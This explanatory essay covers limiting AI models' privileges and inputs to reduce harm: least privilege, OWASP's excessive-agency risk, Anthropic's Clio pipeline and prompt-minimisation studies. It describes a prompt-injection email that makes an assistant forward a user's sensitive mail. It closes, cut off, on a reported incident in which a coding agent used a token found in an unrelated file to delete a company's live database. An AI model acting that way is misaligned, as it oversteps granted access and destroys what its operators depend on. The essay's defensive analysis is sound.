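# Limiting an AI model's privileges and input to reduce the harm from its errors

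## What the harm from a wrong answer depends on

Companies and public bodies use AI models for judgements that people used to make, such as whether a post breaks a website's rules or what a pile of customer complaints is about. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. Better training can make their wrong answers rarer, but the people who deploy a model can also limit the damage a wrong answer does. They can give the model a narrow analysis task, show it only the material the task needs, and withhold the power to publish, restrict accounts or change other systems. Security engineers call such a power a privilege, meaning something a system allows a model or program to do, such as read a file or suspend an account.

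A model's error rate is the share of its judgements that are wrong, and it doesn't measure how much harm those errors do. If one model sorts holiday photographs and another sorts X-rays for a hospital that acts on the labels, the second model's errors do far more harm, even if both models mislabel one picture in fifty.

### Expected harm

A simple product keeps the two apart:

expected harm = N × e × t × h

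Here N is the number of judgements, e is the error rate, t is the share of errors that take effect, and h is the average harm of those errors, allowing for any reversal. If moderators lift wrongful suspensions within the hour, h is small, but it is large if the suspensions cut shopkeepers off from their customers for a month, even if the accounts are later restored.

In a simplified, hypothetical case, a social network has a model review 10,000 posts, each by a different person. The model misjudges 2% of them, and every error is a false positive, so it flags 200 harmless posts. If the model can suspend accounts itself, it wrongly suspends 200 people.

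Now the network takes that privilege away and adds an approval step, where a person or another system must agree before the model's output takes effect. A reviewer reads every flagged post and stops 80% of the wrong flags, so 40 people lose their accounts wrongly instead of 200. The model still makes 200 errors, so a test of its accuracy would give the same result as before. If the reviewer is in a hurry and stops only 20% of the wrong flags, 160 people lose their accounts wrongly.

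| Set-up (invented figures) | Errors by the model | Share that takes effect | Wrongful suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model suspends accounts itself | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| Careful reviewer must agree | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Hurried reviewer must agree | 200 | 80% | 160 |

A reviewer can easily end up in the bottom row. If the model also flags 800 posts correctly, the reviewer has 1,000 flags to read and cannot tell beforehand which 200 are wrong. Reading them takes almost 17 hours at a minute each, but under three hours at ten seconds each. Because four flags in five are right, the reviewer soon gets into the habit of agreeing. People also tend to accept a machine's advice even when their own check would have shown it to be wrong (automation bias).

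The formula leaves some things out. An average doesn't show rare disasters, and one deletion of a company's database, as at PocketOS, can do more harm than thousands of brief suspensions. The errors a reviewer misses may also be worse than the ones she catches, since obvious mistakes are the easiest to stop. In that case, h rises while t falls.

Withholding privileges from a model protects people from its wrong actions, but much less from the violations it misses. If a moderation model judges a real threat harmless, the post stays up. Taking away the model's power to suspend accounts does not prevent this, and a reviewer who sees only flagged posts will never see the threat.

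A model can also cause harm during a task that it completes correctly. This matters most for agents, which are models that carry out a task by repeatedly calling tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses the term "excess-authority errors" for actions that go beyond what the task reasonably needed, even if the final answer is right. For example, an agent that fixes a bug but also wipes a folder would pass a test of the bug fix alone. For agents, e therefore has to include wrong steps as well as wrong answers.

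### Least privilege

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models, because ordinary programs contained bugs and users made mistakes. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974), a paper about an early computer system that many people shared, listed "the principle of least privilege" among five design principles. The principle was meant to reduce interactions among privileged programs, which would in turn reduce the effect of accidents. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They now described the principle's primary use as limiting the damage from an accident or error.

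That makes it a principle about t and h. It doesn't make a program or a clerk err less often. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an airline reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline may not want to let him print the full list of reservations, so that police requests for a passenger list go to the right level of management. With that restriction, a careless agent can still spoil a booking but can't give out the names of everyone on the flight.

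Two of their other principles also apply to AI models. Under "separation of privilege", a lock needs two keys held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. An approval step works the same way, with the model holding one key and the reviewer the other. The keys must be separate, because a reviewer who agrees with whatever the model wrote in effect provides no second check. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, even when a request looks routine.

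A program shows that it has a privilege by presenting a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to another system that its holder may act there. An access token usually has a scope, the set of operations that it permits. If a model has a token with read-only scope for a mailbox, it can open messages, but the mail server rejects any attempt to send one, regardless of the model's judgment. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that counts as incontestable proof of its holder's authority, and many tokens work in much the same way. The server checks the token but does not check the reason for the request, so if the scope includes deletion, the server carries out a mistaken deletion just as it would an intended one.

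### Excessive agency

OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, has a name for the failure to apply least privilege to language models. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a model lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The definition thus covers an honest mistake and a successful attack alike. OWASP traces the vulnerability to three causes, which can occur together:

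- Excessive functionality: the model has tools that its task does not need. A developer wants it to read documents, and the add-on she installs can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: the tool's account on another system can do too much. A tool that only reads from a database logs in with an identity that can also change and delete records.
- Excessive autonomy: high-impact actions go ahead without an independent check. The system deletes a user's documents and never asks the user to confirm.

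OWASP's main example involves prompt injection, which is text that a model reads and wrongly treats as instructions. An assistant has access to a user's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming email, but the add-on its developer chose can also send mail. An attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker, and the model does so.

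Developers cannot simply train models to ignore every instruction they read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents often need to pick up new instructions during a task. An agent cannot learn to use a tool, for example, unless the tool's documentation changes how the agent behaves. Whether an instruction is useful or harmful depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents cannot reliably establish the source.

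OWASP gives one remedy for each cause. The developer can choose an add-on that only reads mail, connect to the mailbox with a read-only token, or require the user to review each draft and press "send". Either of the first two stops the model from sending mail at all. Review works only if the user reads the draft, which a hurried user may not do. None of these remedies stops the model from misreading the attacker's message, so its summary may still be false. OWASP also suggests limiting how fast the add-on can send mail. The limit doesn't prevent the attack, but it reduces the number of messages sent before someone notices.

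OWASP (2026) released the current edition of the list in August and moved excessive agency up from sixth, its place in 2025. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that sponsors the project, puts it third in the September announcement (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, says the entry still concerns functionality, permissions and autonomy beyond what is necessary.

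The ranking uses a new method, which the security company Invicti describes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them with enough detail to classify. It gave these incidents a quarter of the weight and a vote of practitioners three quarters. The two gave similar results for excessive agency, but misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents. Invicti quotes the guide's explanation that where people or programs act on what a model writes, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action", which raises t in the formula. The incident counts are limited evidence, because the databases hold only what somebody noticed and reported, and OWASP says prompt injection scores low in them partly because so many teams defend against it.

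### Which limit changes which term

A narrow task affects e, and it also affects t by making the reviewer's work easier. A model that may only choose one of five labels for a post can choose the wrong label, but it cannot invent an accusation or write faulty code. A reviewer can also check a label against a post in seconds, while a ten-page report would take her longer. However, e may still be high, because some narrow questions are hard.

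Knowing what the job is also makes it possible to grant only the privileges it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of privileges. An agent meant to handle any request has no fixed set. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this tempts developers to grant a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

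Input minimisation means giving the model only the material its task needs. It most reliably reduces exposure, because the model cannot leak a phone number it never received or follow an injection in an email it never read. Some hostile text will usually remain, because a stranger wrote the post under review. Input minimisation can raise or lower e. Removing the earlier messages in a thread may make a joke between friends look like a threat, while removing the author's name and follower count may help the model judge the words more fairly. Only a test on the specific task can show which effect is larger.

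Removing privileges affects t, and also h if the remaining privileges allow only reversible actions. Leaving a powerful tool in place and instructing the model to use it sparingly may not be enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents in eight domains, giving them a choice between tools with different privileges where the weaker tool was sufficient. The agents commonly picked the stronger tool, and did so more after a tool had failed temporarily. Instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection after such failures. Further training on tool choice substantially reduced unnecessary use of the powerful tools, but only removing a tool ensures that the agent never uses it.

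The same reasoning applies to a second model that checks the first one's actions. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a checker that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. This works well against accidents, as it cuts t to a hundredth, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 63%. Real attackers succeed more often than this because they search for inputs that work. A rule that the mail server enforces on every request gives them no such chance, provided that the programmers have implemented it correctly.

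These safeguards have drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes that researchers judge a least-privilege mechanism by its false denials, its delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks it prevents. In the invented example, the drawbacks include the reviewer's 17 hours and any real violation that stays online until she reviews it.

Privileges that look harmless separately can also allow harm in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewing each agent's permissions can miss what several agents can do together. For example, one agent may be unable to publish but able to write to a shared file, and another may publish whatever it finds in that file. Or an agent may have no access to sensitive data but be able to approve someone else's access. The framework identifies possible routes to harm and does not measure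 how often harm occurs through them, but it shows why it is a mistake to estimate t from the model's own privileges alone. People can also be such a route. If staff carry out every recommendation a model writes, t is close to 1 even though the model can only write.

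## Clio: a narrow analysis task with stripped-down input

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted to know what people use Claude for without having its staff read their conversations. In December 2024 it published Clio, a system in which models read the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's design and Anthropic's tests of it. The models summarise and sort text, and the paper describes no step at which a model can act on a user's account.

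### From a conversation to a label

Suppose the owner of a small-town bakery asks Claude to help her write to her bank about a missed loan payment. She mentions her name, the bakery's name and her phone number.

Clio starts from a random sample of conversations. In the 2024 version, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each one and answers set questions about attributes that Anthropic calls facets, such as the user's request or language. The prompt limits open-ended answers to two sentences and forbids phone numbers and all proper nouns, including names and places. The baker's conversation might become "The user asked for help writing to a bank about a late loan payment." Later steps receive only this sentence, without her name or phone number, though Haiku still sees the full conversation.

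Next, a program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into clusters of similar ones, and the baker's summary joins others about letters to lenders. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It counts accounts because one person might hold hundreds of conversations about her own unusual lawsuit, and a description of that cluster would describe her. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the minimum. Willison (2024), in his blog post *Clio*, says the goal is at least 1,000 users per cluster.

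A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, then gives each group a name of at most ten words and a two-sentence description, again with instructions to leave out private information. It receives a random sample of 50 summaries from the group, along with 50 similar ones from outside it to help it find what sets the group apart. If the first step failed to remove the bakery's name, the name would probably appear in only one of the group's 50 summaries, and a description of what they have in common should omit it.

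The minimum group size can't prevent every leak, since a thousand customers might all mention the same bakery. So another model rates each group's name and description for privacy from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify a person or a very small group, and a 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio removes groups that score below 3.

Finally, Claude arranges the remaining groups under broader headings. An analyst sees a map or tree of group names and descriptions, with each group's size and breakdowns by facets such as language. She might learn what share of users wanted help with letters to lenders, but she can't open the baker's conversation, which only a few authorised staff can do.

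### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic designed and ran all of the tests in the 2024 paper.

| What Anthropic tested | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries | 96% accurate |
| Grouping | Reviewers checked 5,904 assignments across 183 groups | About 3% of conversations did not clearly belong |
| Whole pipeline, ordinary topics | Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations, in 15 languages, into 20 known topics | 94% correct |
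| Whole pipeline, harmful topics | Clio sorted 19,488 artificial conversations into 18 known topics | 84% correct |
| Privacy | A model rated the text at three stages for a sample of 5,000 real conversations | Private information in about 10% of conversations, 1.5% of summaries and no group descriptions |

Half of the 200 conversations in the first test came from a random sample, and Anthropic's automated safety tools had flagged the other half. The model summarized the random half accurately 93% of the time. Its main error was to leave out some of the requests in long conversations, and it tended to keep the more harmful ones.

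The 94% figure comes from a test that was easier than discovering topics unaided. Clio received the correct list of 20 topics before the final sorting, so the test measured whether it could still identify a conversation's topic after summarising and grouping. Claude also wrote the artificial conversations, which may be tidier than real ones. When Clio had to create its own headings, it filed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

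The privacy test has a more serious weakness. It used a model applying the same 1-to-5 scale as Clio's own final check, so a private detail that the model fails to recognise passes the check and also counts as safe in the test. Anthropic tested the rater separately, and it classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly. But Anthropic had made the private examples by adding fictional private details to harmless descriptions, so they may not resemble the leaks that get through in practice. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical conversations. They found that private details could survive the summarising steps and that the automated check missed the leaks.

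Every step except the minimum size depends on a model following its instructions. *Urania* (2025) classes Clio's protections as heuristic and proposes a system with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the published output. The guarantee holds however badly the language model behaves, but it makes the results less useful. Annamalai and colleagues cite a finding by Urania's developers that the system covers topics markedly less well.

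A minimum group size also keeps some groups from being published. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this loss with 3,000 artificial conversations and a simpler system than Clio. When the group descriptions quoted users' text, they leaked planted details, such as email addresses, from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleted text that matched known patterns. The leaks fell to zero, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The test's design partly explains the lack of leaks, because the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings.

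### Errors in a statistic

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the result is usually a percentage. Web and mobile app development, for instance, made up more than 10% of a million conversations from October 2024. If Clio puts a few conversations in the wrong group, the percentage changes slightly and no user loses anything.

Errors matter much more when they put conversations in the same wrong group. Suppose that 10,000 of a million conversations are about hacking, and that Clio labels all of them correctly but also labels 3% of the rest as hacking. It would count 39,700 conversations, so a true share of 1% would look like almost 4%, and three in four of the conversations counted would be harmless. A company that trusted the figure might restrict security questions for everyone. If the same errors were spread across thousands of groups, no single total would change much.

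Clio's errors tend to make conversations look worse than they were. In one of Clio's prompts, Anthropic wrote that groups which "clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", because it wanted the system to reveal abuse. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a guide for outside researchers, warns that descriptions are sometimes uncharitable. Ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence".

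The wording of a question can produce false findings. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will report a fault even where it behaved well, and Clio will group these faults into what looks like evidence of a widespread problem. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to select conversations with a separate classifier first. It also advises against using these open-ended groups to measure how common a harm is, partly because two runs on the same data produce different groups.

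### Errors in enforcement

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse, with some of the protections removed. Tamkin and colleagues state that these safety runs use neither the minimum group size nor the privacy check, and that staff can link the results to individual accounts. The minimum group size would otherwise filter out a ring of ten abusive accounts. Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorised staff. Its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, calls this "a different version of Clio".

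The best-known case is a network of automated accounts that Anthropic found in late September 2024, according to its announcement, *Clio* (2024). Clio had grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a filter that checked conversations one at a time would have passed them all. Designated members of the trust and safety team, who are allowed to read flagged conversations, reviewed the group. After investigating the accounts further, Anthropic concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them.

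People therefore decided on the bans after Clio flagged the suspected abuse. Tamkin and colleagues don't say who gave final approval, how many accounts Anthropic removed or how many removals were mistakes, so the case shows that Clio can find abuse but not how often the bans were wrong.

The Clio paper says that Anthropic takes no automated action "based solely on Clio clusters", and the announcement adds "at this time". This is a company policy, which Anthropic could change more easily than a technical barrier such as a read-only token. The word "solely" also means the policy would allow an automatic ban based on Clio's output combined with some other signal.

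Human review matters because a summary omits much of what separates abuse from innocent behaviour. Marketing students given the same exercise might all ask for keywords on the same topic, and their summaries could look just like the spammers'. An investigator who reads only the group's name has less information than the model was given when it wrote that name, but she can recover the details the summaries left out by opening the conversations and examining the accounts.

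Anthropic has also used Clio to find conversations that its safety classifiers wrongly flagged. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, and compared the scores with the classifiers' output. The two broadly agreed across groups of conversations (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had flagged job seekers asking for help with their own résumés and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers also often missed harmful material, such as translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers treated Claude's scores as correct because they closely matched human ratings of 200 conversations (a correlation of 0.84). That match is good enough to identify obvious mistakes, such as the flagged résumés, but not to decide close cases, where either Claude or the classifiers could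 be wrong.

If a summary makes a harmful request sound harmless, Clio puts the conversation in a harmless group and nobody has a reason to open it. Clio also looks for patterns across many conversations, so it will usually miss a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic keeps the number of groups secret because an abuser who knew it could estimate how much activity would escape notice. Tamkin and colleagues therefore warn that Clio can't prove a kind of behaviour is absent.

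### Use in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 accuracy figures are for an early version of Clio. Anthropic has since retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the group descriptions, and researchers have used Clio more widely. A 2025 study applied it to more than four million conversations to find out which economic tasks people do with Claude's help.

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and reported on a pilot in which outsiders designed their own studies. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), the partners were METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The partners received only group descriptions and counts. Anthropic's staff read every description before handing it over, and altered or removed fewer than 5% of the groups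 in each study. When the descriptions reveal misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, which can prompt a safety review.

For the pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published data. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project through its distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will hide more small groups. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit doesn't rule out their own attack, because it assumed a less capable attacker.

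In the pilot, the partners first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check each answer against the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading groups on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative writing. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations. It withdrew one question from the Oxford study because it suspected that poor wording had distorted the results.

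Readers can miss this uncertainty when they see a neat label with a precise percentage. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, yet each conversation goes into only one group. It also cautions that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic, while newer studies ask Claude for harder judgements. For example, the Stanford group reported that people handed Claude work with serious consequences in over half of conversations, but the 2024 tests don't show how often Claude judges that correctly. METR checked one such judgement without opening anyone's conversation. It asked Claude to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI and found that the estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of software developers.

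## Experiments in removing material from prompts

Anthropic itself decided which details Clio should leave out of its summaries. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much personal information can be removed from a prompt before the answer gets worse. Data minimisation is the data-protection principle that an organisation should limit personal data to what a stated purpose requires. Input minimisation is broader because it also covers material other than personal data, such as an irrelevant web page.

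### The search for the least disclosure

The experiment starts with a prompt in which GPT-4o has marked each personal detail, such as a name, a place or an illness. A program can then remove a detail such as "New York" and leave a placeholder that marks a missing location, generalise it to "a city in the U.S.", or keep it.

Zhou and colleagues write the aim as an optimisation problem:

maximise Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

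Here x is the prompt and a is the list of choices, one per detail. τ applies the choices to the prompt, F is the model that answers the resulting prompt, and R replaces the placeholders in the answer with the original details. Priv measures privacy and Util measures usefulness. γ is the lowest acceptable usefulness, so the search can't increase privacy by letting usefulness fall below γ.

Suppose Maria writes to a chatbot, "I'm Maria, a nurse. Plan a Saturday in Leeds for me." The search first tests each detail separately. The chatbot can't suggest real places if "Leeds" is removed or replaced with "a city in England", so the search keeps "Leeds". Her name and job can each still be kept, made vaguer or removed, which makes nine combinations. The search tries the most private one first, with both details removed, and stops if the answer is good enough. Otherwise it restores a little information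 at a time, such as "a health worker" for the missing job, and tries the most private untested version next.

A small model selects the more private of two versions of a prompt. Its selection matched the human raters' on 71% of 150 test pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least four in five raters agreed with each other. Fewer than four in five agreed on over half of the pairs, so the "least" disclosure is only approximate.

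Zhou and colleagues judged usefulness in two ways. For open-ended requests, GPT-4o compared the new answer with the model's answer to the full prompt. The new answer passed if it covered every key point of the request. GPT-4o treated the full-prompt answer as good, so a new answer could pass even if it repeated a mistake from the full-prompt answer. For multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose the correct option in all five runs.

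### How much the models needed

The open-ended prompts came from real chatbot conversations, 176 of them from a collection called ShareGPT and 139 from WildChat. The multiple-choice questions were 108 medical ones from MedQA and 110 legal ones from CaseHOLD. Zhou and colleagues ran the search for nine models, including these five:

| Model | Removed (open-ended) | Generalised (open-ended) | Kept (open-ended) | Removed (multiple-choice) |
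|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

More capable models generally needed fewer details, perhaps because they are better at working out a request from what remains. The pattern has exceptions. On multiple-choice questions, 96.4% of details could be removed for the fairly small Mistral Small 3.1, but only 79.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

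The kind of detail mattered too. In the ShareGPT prompts, GPT-5 needed only one of 172 names left unchanged, but 43 of 327 places. Places, like the one in Maria's request, affect the content of an answer more often than names do.

Removal also protected the details fairly well. From the remaining text, two other models correctly guessed 3% to 8% of the removed details and 6% to 15% of the generalised ones, depending on the dataset.

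The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence than they look. Zhou and colleagues kept a question only if all nine models had answered it correctly five times with the full text. This made it easier to blame later errors on the missing details, but it also excluded harder questions, where details may matter most. GPT-5 still passed the medical questions after 709 of 743 health details were removed. A doctor could hardly diagnose a patient from what was left, so the model may have used clues in the answer options or remembered the questions, which Zhou and colleagues warn may have been in the training data. The result therefore doesn't show that a hospital could safely withhold 95% of a patient's health details.

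Prompts also contain other kinds of redundant material. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, cut an average of 65% of the characters from the worked examples in a prompt, and the six models they tested still produced the same logical formulas. The prompts for the two largest models could be cut the most. Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, shortened 60 machine-written prompts to between 4% and 25% of their length on average, depending on the model and method, and got answers with similar meanings. They didn't measure whether the answers were correct, and answers with similar meanings can still differ on an important fact.

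### Letting a model minimise its own input

The search is too slow for everyday use because it may call the model many times for one prompt. For open-ended requests, it also needs the model's answer to the full prompt for comparison, so the model has already received every detail before the search identifies the unnecessary ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models could predict the minimum detail needed in one step. The models mostly left in too much, and they tended to generalise details rather than remove them, despite being told that removal protects privacy better. For the legal questions, the search found that GPT-4.1 didn't need 401 of the 402 details. When GPT-4.1 made the choice itself, it removed none of them, generalised 380 and kept 22. GPT-5 did better, but it removed only 55% of details from the medical questions, while the search removed 96%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 97%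 of the health details.

Some predictions made the opposite error and removed details that the answer needed. A company that relies on a model to minimise its own input can therefore expose details needlessly in some prompts and get worse answers to others. The model also has to read the full prompt to choose what to remove, so removal protects the details only from later steps or other companies' systems.

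Zhou and colleagues suggest that a small model on the user's own device could clean the prompt before it leaves, but their smallest model couldn't reliably produce a list of choices in the required format. A developer could instead run the search on sample prompts in advance and turn the results into fixed rules. A rule that always removes email addresses would be fairly safe, since GPT-5 needed none of the four addresses in the ShareGPT prompts, though that is a tiny sample. Doing the same with places would have spoiled Maria's plan.

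### Irrelevant text

These experiments tested whether answers stay as good with less input. There is also some evidence for the stronger claim that answers get better. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports that all six models tested did worse on maths word problems as the number of irrelevant statements added rose from one to fifteen. On problems that took five steps of reasoning, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen.

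Extra material can also lower a model's score on factual questions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that when a model's developers gave it related documents that didn't contain the answer, its score fell by 30–40% relative to its score without documents. A model that got 50 questions right would then get only 30 to 35. The developers reduced the loss to 10% by training the model on questions with irrelevant documents attached.

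Average accuracy can hide much of the effect of irrelevant text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long strings of meaningless made-up words before questions from four standard tests. They asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any test, because some questions became harder and others easier, and the changes largely cancelled out. On a set of difficult science questions, Mistral-Large-3 lost 3 points on average, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 53 points. GPT-5.5's accuracy on its worst-affected tenth never fell by more than about 12 points.

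The affected questions differed from one model to another, so a developer can't easily predict which cases are at risk. GPT-5.4 became much steadier when Zhang and colleagues let it reason before answering, though it still did much worse on some questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite even gained 8.5 points on the science questions when they added the meaningless text.

Trimming the input may not improve a model's judgement. A social network might remove irrelevant text from its moderation prompts and find that the model has the same overall error rate but wrongly flags different people.

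### Missing context

Trimming a prompt can also remove context the model needs. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) notes that the same message on the gaming platform can be harmless or part of an attempt to groom a child, depending on the conversation around it. The study therefore grouped messages into blocks of 50 lines before judging them.

*VASTU* (2026) measures the effect of context on a related task, recognising which comments a Reddit community values. Models received a comment alone, then with a description of the community, and then with both the description and the parent comment it replied to. The last version improved every model's score the most, but GPT-4o still scored only 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Small models trained on this task scored 0.64 to 0.65 from the comment alone, so the lack of the parent comment explained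 only part of GPT-4o's difficulty.

Human raters' judgments of toxicity seem to depend heavily on context. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined comments on news sites. The original raters saw each comment alone and called 7.2% of a set of replies toxic. Other raters, who also saw the message each reply answered, called only 1.2% of them toxic. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two groups.

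The same context, the message each reply answered, didn't fix Claude Haiku 5.5's bias against comments containing "you" or "your". Among comments that the original raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those with neither word and 51% of those with four or more uses of them. People say "you" more often deep in a thread, so Haiku's labels made conversations look more toxic as they went on, although the raters' labels showed no such rise. With the added context, the distortion grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of reply.

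Extra context can introduce errors. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a language model wrote background information for each post, and a classifier read both. With the background, the classifier missed 158 hateful posts that it had caught without it (3.6% of the test set) and flagged 187 harmless posts that it had previously passed (4.4%). These counts don't include any errors that the background corrected. Many of the missed posts were short and openly hateful but had long explanations attached, which may have made them look more like descriptions than attacks.

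### A quoted insult

Suppose a family moves to a small town and Tom writes on the town's forum, "They're vermin." Dana replies, "'They're vermin.' Would you say that to their children?" She quotes the insult to condemn it, and the forum's model has to classify her reply as abusive or not.

If the model receives only Dana's reply, the forum exposes only her words and an unnamed "they". But the model can't tell whether anyone else wrote the insult, and Dana's "you" may also make it more likely to flag her reply. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that language models confuse using harmful words with quoting them, and so flag posts that argue against hatred or misinformation. Prompts that taught the models the difference reduced these errors. The opposite error is also possible, since a model that treats quotation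 marks as proof of quoting would pass a writer's own insult if it were in quotes.

Adding Tom's message shows whose insult it was and makes Dana's question easier to recognise as a rebuke. It also exposes Tom's words, which might include the family's name or street. A program could replace those with placeholders, but it would have to keep the insult because the judgement depends on it. The model may still blame Dana for Tom's hostility, or treat the exchange as a quarrel and flag both of them. Yue and Vance found that when both messages addressed someone, Haiku flagged 36% of harmless replies at the first level of reply and 50% at the fifth level or deeper. Tom could also hide instructions to the model in his message.

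Dana's full history would help if she had a habit of posting insults in quotation marks to get around the rules. But it could expose years of posts about her health, her politics and her son's school, along with the names of people she had talked to. Most of it would have nothing to do with this reply, and irrelevant text can change a judgement unpredictably. The model might also judge Dana's reputation instead of her post. If moderators had wrongly removed ten of her earlier posts for quoting insults, she would look like a repeat offender, which would make another false positive more likely.

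A forum can reduce a user's history to a single number. Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments*, used the share of each user's earlier comments that moderators had left online. They tested it along with other context, such as the article's title, on 124,640 comments from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, half of which moderators had deleted. The context helped two older kinds of neural network but not GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number reveals far less about Dana than her posts would, but it still includes the moderators' mistakes. If they had deleted ten of her 100 posts, all wrongly, her score would be 90% when it should be 100%.

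For Dana's reply, Tom's message is the most useful addition, because the right label depends on whose insult it is. The forum could give the model those two posts and let a human reviewer open Dana's history only if he is still unsure after reading them.

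## PocketOS: a credential that could delete a company's database

Limiting a model's input matters more when the model can act, because the input may include a credential. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to delete the company's live database.

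### The deletion

Most of this account comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on 25 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. He doesn't say which credential failed. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

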